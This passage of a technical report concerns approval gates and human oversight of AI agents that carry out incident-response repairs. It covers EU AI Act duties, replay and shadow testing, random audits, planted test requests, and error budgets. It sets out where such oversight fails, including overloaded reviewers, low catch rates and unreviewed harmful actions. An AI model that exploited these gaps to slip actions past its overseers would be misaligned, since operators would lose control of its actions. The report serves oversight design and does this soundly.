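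NeuBird gives its agent more control than either company does. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reports an interview with the company's president, Venkat Ramakrishnan, about a product that directs the whole incident response and brings people in when it needs their judgment. Ramakrishnan says some customers were receiving millions of alerts a day while their teams stayed the same size or shrank. He also says the agent can roll out a security patch in "milliseconds to seconds" under the customer's approvals and gates. No engineer can read a request in milliseconds, so at that speed the approval must be a rule the customer set in advance.

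### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve every action, even for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it safely. The degree of oversight must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

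The high-risk list in Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. According to the Act's introductory text, such components directly protect the infrastructure itself, or people's health, safety and property, as does a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. A remediation agent that restarts a shop's payment service probably falls outside this definition. An agent that can change the cooling or fire protection of a data centre may fall within it.

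These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

An operator with a system in this class could probably reassign reviews based on load, since that helps keep oversight effective. A gate that lets safety-related actions run because everyone is busy would be harder to defend. Article 14 doesn't specify how many requests one person can handle, but an engineer with 40 unread approvals is hardly overseeing the system effectively. The operator would also have trouble showing that it had given that engineer the support Article 26 requires.

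## Testing the gate before and after it goes live

An operator that must show its oversight works needs evidence from its own system, because most tests of approval gates come from simulations or other kinds of work. It can gather this evidence in stages by replaying past incidents, running the new gate without letting it act, allowing it to release reversible actions, and then widening its scope. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in network and IT operations, recommends a similar order, with test systems between replay and production.

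### Replaying past incidents

In a replay, the team feeds past proposals to the new gate, along with the on-call load at the time, and records which ones the gate would have escalated. This shows the escalation rate hour by hour and whether engineers could have kept up. The team should set the threshold on older incidents and test it on newer ones. It should also remove near-duplicates, since alerts often recur and a gate tuned on one copy will do well on the next.

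A replay can't show how an incident would have ended under a different gate. According to *READY or Not*, saved runs can replace new ones only if a review doesn't change what happens next. That condition usually fails for repairs. If the new gate had held the first of three restarts, for example, the agent might never have proposed the other two. The replay is therefore most reliable for the first decision in each incident. To test later decisions, the team needs a system where it can inject a fault and let the incident continue to its end.

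The test system is also the place to check rollbacks. Bilal and colleagues give a hypothetical example of 40 trial changes to a network, half of them faulty, in which the automation reverses 18 of the 20 faulty changes and 2 of the 20 sound ones. The useful results are the rollback rates for faulty changes (90%) and sound changes (10%). The overall rate of 50% is less useful because deciding each rollback by coin toss would give the same rate on average.

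The team should first confirm that a rejection stops the action. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that a review can record a rejection without blocking the action. An engineer can test this by rejecting a harmless repair, letting another request expire, and disconnecting the chat tool, and checking after each step that nothing ran.

### Comparing gates at equal escalation rates

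A gate that escalates more actions will usually stop more harmful ones, even if it chooses badly. In the invented shift of 120 actions, 6 of them harmful, suppose reviewers catch half of the harmful actions they see. A gate that escalates 50% of actions at random stops 1.5 harmful ones on average. A gate that escalates only 20%, but is twice as likely as chance to pick a harmful action, stops 1.2. The random gate would stop only 0.6 if it also escalated 20%. This is why Dai and colleagues' matched comparison was more informative than their main test.

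Two gates with the same number of reviews can still differ in when those reviews took place. Suppose two gates each escalate 600 of 2,000 proposals, choosing at random within each period. Half of the proposals arrive in quiet hours, when 2% are harmful and engineers catch 50% of the harmful ones they review. The other half arrive in busy hours, when 8% are harmful.

| | Fixed gate | Adaptive gate |
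|---|---|---|
| Escalations in quiet hours | 300 | 500 |
| Escalations in busy hours | 300 | 100 |
| Harmful actions stopped, if busy engineers catch 20% | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| Harmful actions stopped, if busy engineers catch 5% | 4.2 | 5.4 |

The adaptive gate does better only if busy engineers catch less than 12.5% of harmful actions. A team can't tell whether they do from an overall catch rate, so it should report escalations, catch rates and harmful actions separately for each level of load.

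The test should also split the results by business criticality. A gate could let through fewer harmful actions in total but more on the payment service, where each one costs 50 times as much as on the internal tool.

### Measuring how much review an agent needs

*READY or Not* shows how to turn test results into a required amount of review. Its agents audited 750 hospital cases, answering questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent also stated its confidence, and the gate sent the answer to a clinician if that confidence was below a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

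Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. Meeting a reliability target of 76% required human review of 39.2% of cases for GPT-5.4 but only 29.6% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The published figures imply that about 84% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers on the test cases were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's.

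These results assume that reviewed cases end correctly 90% of the time. For Sonnet 5, the formula for overall success given earlier becomes:

`0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.90 = 0.856`

Nobody measured the 90% accuracy of review, and changing it changes the answer a great deal.

| Assumed accuracy of review | Review needed, GPT-5.4 | Review needed, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% |
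| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

The two agents need almost the same amount of review if reviewers are perfect, but the amounts differ by 27 percentage points if reviewers are right 80% of the time. If the team keeps the thresholds chosen for 90% reviewer accuracy, GPT-5.4 meets the target only while reviewers are right at least 80.5% of the time, while Sonnet 5 meets it down to 67.7%. An agent with little margin is a poor match for a gate whose reviewers are often busy, because reviewer accuracy may drop below the required level during an incident.

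This accuracy differs from a catch rate because it covers every reviewed case, including those the agent had already got right. A clinician who approved everything unread could therefore still score well. To calculate the same accuracy for repairs, a team would need the catch rate and the rate of wrongly rejected repairs.

The thresholds also perform better on the cases used to choose them than on new ones. The researchers therefore aimed 5 points above each target when choosing thresholds, then required the lower end of a 95% confidence range to reach the target on the test cases. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of the gates passed with the 5-point margin, compared with 46% without it. One system, GLM-5.2, needed review of 10.9% of cases and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but it failed because the lower end of its range was 72.5%, below the target.

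Teams should compare agents at several targets, because a comparison at only one can still be misleading. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate alone, and Qwen's confidence was more informative, yet Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases and MiniMax on 33.9%. Qwen's stated confidence took a limited number of values, so the nearest usable threshold sent far more cases to review than the target required.

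### Running the gate without letting it act

*Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, includes a shadow mode in which the new gate records its decisions without enforcing them, while the old gate still controls which actions run. If the old gate sends every action to an engineer, the team gets a human decision on each one and can see what happened after each approved repair. The team can then count the harmful repairs that the new gate would have released.

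Shadow mode uses live traffic and current load, so it can expose problems that a replay misses, such as an outdated service map or an incident count that arrives ten minutes late. It should run long enough to include several serious incidents, which the team can stage if none happen.

Shadow mode can't show whether engineers read more carefully when they get fewer requests, because they still get all the old ones. Those requests also take up their time, so the on-call load measured in shadow mode is higher than it would be if the adaptive gate were live. As a result, the gate may escalate less in shadow mode than it would after launch. The team can correct for this by subtracting the time engineers spend on reviews the new gate would have skipped.

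### Releasing one type of action at a time

The first actions to run without approval should be reversible ones on less critical services. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends setting the permission, warning signs, checkpoint and recovery route separately for each class of action. A single level of autonomy for the whole agent is less useful because the same agent can take both trivial and consequential actions. Jarmak advises widening authority one class at a time and keeping separate records of approvals, modifications and outcomes, so that a hundred successful cache flushes would not count towards letting the agent restart services without approval. Jarmak's scheme always requires confirmation for destructive operations, but by the monograph's own account the scheme rests on thin evidence.

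Undoing an agent's action doesn't always correct the mistake behind it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using a language model to label each run. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. Most of the runs involved research questions rather than repairs, but an agent with a wrong diagnosis could likewise repeat a restart that an engineer has just reversed. A rollback should therefore also withdraw the agent's permission to retry the same repair during that incident.

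Some teams may reasonably stop at an early stage. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system whose agents run scientific computing jobs. The agents can read logs and change files in the user's project without asking, but they need confirmation for higher-risk changes and every job submission. Its developers haven't moved any class of action to full autonomy.

A new version of the agent can make earlier evidence obsolete. *READY or Not* ties each result to specific versions of the agent, its tools and the system around it, and requires a new test when any of them changes materially. A team whose vendor updates the model every month may never collect enough evidence on one version to release rarer repairs from human approval.

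### Auditing actions that nobody reviewed

Once the gate is live, selective feedback can hide its mistakes, as it did for some of the learning algorithms described earlier. If the gate releases a harmful repair and nobody reviews it, the team may never find out, particularly if the damage is a few lost orders rather than an outage. A record with no harmful automated repairs therefore doesn't prove that the gate works.

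The remedy is to audit a random sample of the released actions afterwards. The gate should make the random choice before the repair runs, so that nobody can favour cases that ended well. Auditing doesn't delay the repair, and a rested engineer can do the audit the next day. The system must save its state at the time of the action, since evidence of harm may be gone by the time of the audit.

If the audits find no harmful action, the true rate could still be above zero. With a true rate of p, the chance of finding none in n audits is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

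`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%, for n = 300`

In the hypothetical shift, 84 actions run without review. If 1% of them were harmful, that would still mean almost one harmful action per shift. If the team audits 5% of the 84, it needs 71 shifts, or about five weeks, to complete 300 audits. At 10 minutes per audit, this takes 50 hours in total.

The 1% upper bound also depends on auditors recognising every harmful action. If they recognise half, the bound is 2%. If they recognise only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, it is about 7%. Auditors will probably do better because they can see what happened after the repair, but the team should check by having two people audit some of the same actions.

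Splitting the results by load makes them even less certain. If only 30 of the 300 audited actions ran while engineers were busy, finding no errors in those 30 leaves an upper bound of 9.5% on the error rate for busy periods. An adaptive gate releases more actions then, so the team should audit a larger share of them and weight the results when estimating the overall rate. Jarmak describes the same problem in tests of automated graders, where a sample of 100 that mirrors ordinary work may contain only two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

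Audits don't cover rejected repairs. To learn whether the gate or the engineers are blocking good repairs, the team can try a random sample of the rejected ones on a test system.

### Planting test requests and paying for them

Audits measure what the gate releases. Planted test requests display a harmful repair in place of a harmless one to measure how often engineers catch it. One test per shift uses 10 of the 360 minutes available for review. Detecting a large decline in the catch rate would take roughly 210 tests, or 35 hours of review time.

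The tests also have less visible drawbacks. If an engineer rejects the planted text, the real repair is delayed. If the engineer approves it, they may believe that a restart is under way when something else has run. The software should therefore reveal the test as soon as the engineer decides and, after a rejection, show the real request. But revealing the test may make the engineer more alert for the rest of the shift, which would make the measured catch rate too high. This is a reason to keep the tests rare.

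Engineers may also resent being tricked or start treating odd requests as tests. The team should tell them in advance that tests will happen, without saying when, and keep individual results out of performance reviews. Planting a test during a serious outage is hard to justify, but the team needs to know the catch rate under load to set up an adaptive gate. Staged incidents partly solve this problem, although engineers may behave differently if they know an incident is staged.

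### Reducing autonomy as an error budget runs down

Site reliability engineers already use error budgets, which turn an availability target into an allowance for failure. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, propose extending the idea to agents' decisions:

`budget = (1 − target share of good decisions) × number of decisions`

A team that expects 2,000 automated repairs in a month and wants 99% of them to be good has a budget of 20 bad ones. While plenty of the budget remains, the agent may do more without approval. As the budget runs down, more actions go to people, and once it is used up, the agent's scope can't grow. Telukunta and colleagues require only that autonomy never rises as the budget falls, so each team has to decide when and by how much to reduce it. They haven't tested the rule; their three studies classify public records of agent failures, tools and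 deployments.

An error budget tracks how often the agent has been wrong, while a load-based threshold tracks whether anyone has time to check its actions, so the two can conflict during an outage. Suppose the agent has made 12 of the 20 bad repairs its budget allows by the third week, then makes 8 more in one afternoon during an outage. The budget is now used up, and a strict version of the rule sends every action to a person. The agent proposes 10 actions an hour, but the engineer has only a tenth of each hour free and can review 0.6. After three hours, 28 requests are waiting. A load-based gate would have let most of them run without review, even though the agent's repairs had just been making things worse.

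The team needs both rules in this situation. It can use the error budget to decide which types of action may run without review, and load to decide who reviews the rest and when. If the budget is used up and the engineer is busy, the team uses the options described earlier for when no reviewer is free. Telukunta and colleagues also argue that oversight capacity must match agents' behaviour at peak load rather than on average. A team that adopts their budget therefore needs to plan, before an outage, how to staff the extra reviews it will trigger.

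The budget reacts only after harm has happened, whereas load can change the gate in advance. It also counts only the bad repairs that somebody notices, so selective feedback makes it overstate how much is left. Audit results should therefore count toward the budget. If a 5% random audit finds two harmful repairs, the best estimate is that about 40 took place, which is twice the month's budget.

### What field studies have measured

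The closest thing to field evidence is *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio and Xie, 2025), a study of one Amazon Web Services team's agent over 17 weeks and 232 incident tickets. Eight engineers took turns on call, a week at a time. The agent read each new ticket, consulted the runbook and logs, and posted an assessment, typically within 36 seconds. In the second phase, it also compared its assessment with what the engineer had eventually done and suggested changes to the runbook.

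D'Antonio and Xie measured the time to resolve each ticket, the number of runbook changes, and the text's length, structure and specificity. They report that resolution times trended downwards and that engineers liked the system, but acknowledge that their metrics aren't fully convincing.

The weekly figures don't show a lasting improvement. Tickets from automatic alarms took an average of 4.2 days in the first phase and 4.7 in the second, and customers' tickets went from 7.8 days to 9.6. The engineers made 28 runbook changes for 77 tickets in the first phase and 21 for 155 in the second, so they made fewer changes per ticket after the agent began suggesting them. In two consecutive busy weeks of the second phase, with 48 tickets, they made two changes. D'Antonio and Xie attribute this to lack of time, although the engineers also made few changes in some quiet weeks. Busy engineers could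 also neglect approvals they see as optional.

The agent in the study only gave advice, so there were no escalation policies to compare and no approval gate, escalation rate or harmful automated actions to measure. The agent was active throughout, so there is no period without it to compare against. A different engineer was on duty each week, so a good week could be due to the engineer, the incidents or the agent. The study also measured time in whole days, which is too coarse to detect a 10-minute wait for approval.

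Bilal and colleagues analysed 185 sources from a search that ran to the end of May 2026, with an update to 28 August. Of these, 28 directly evaluated language models on operations work, and 13 of those described operational systems. Eight of the 13 described systems that could only read information. None of the 13 tested the whole sequence of proposing a repair, checking it independently, carrying it out and rolling it back. Bilal and colleagues also found no study devoted to how people change over time as they work with such an agent, including whether they tire of reviews, trust it too much or lose the skill to manage without it.

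### A trial that compares gates across shifts

A field trial could avoid the main problems of the AWS study by assigning gates at random to whole shifts. Each engineer would work some shifts with a fixed gate and others with an adaptive one in the same week, so differences between people and weeks would largely cancel out. Running both gates in shadow mode would show which settings make them escalate the same share of actions over a month. A third gate would omit the load input, as in the smaller trial proposed earlier. No gate in the trial would release irreversible actions on critical services.

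The main outcome would be the number of harmful actions that run per shift, including those that an engineer approved. Auditors who don't know which gate was active would check a random tenth of everything that ran. If 5 harmful actions run per shift under the fixed gate and 4 under the adaptive one, the audits would find an average of 0.5 and 0.4 per shift. The trial would need about 700 shifts per gate to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. One team running two shifts a day would take almost two years to compare two gates, while ten teams would take ten weeks. Testing the third gate as well would take the ten teams another five weeks.

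That is a minimum, because harmful actions cluster in outages, which makes chance differences larger. If auditing 12 actions per shift takes 2 hours, comparing two gates takes about 2,800 hours. Software that detects damage could reduce that time, with people checking a sample of its results.

Planting one request per shift would give 700 planted requests for each gate, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 17% to 23%. The researchers should define a busy hour before the trial, and report catch rates, harmful actions and recovery times separately for busy hours and for critical services. They should also count expired requests and calls to a second engineer, since a gate could reduce the primary engineer's load by moving the work to someone else.

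Ten weeks is too short to see whether engineers lose skills. Some teams could keep their assigned gate for a year and repair staged faults without the agent every few months. Following a suggestion by Bilal and colleagues, the researchers could also test handovers by asking the incoming engineer to state the current diagnosis, what the agent has already done, and the next safe step.
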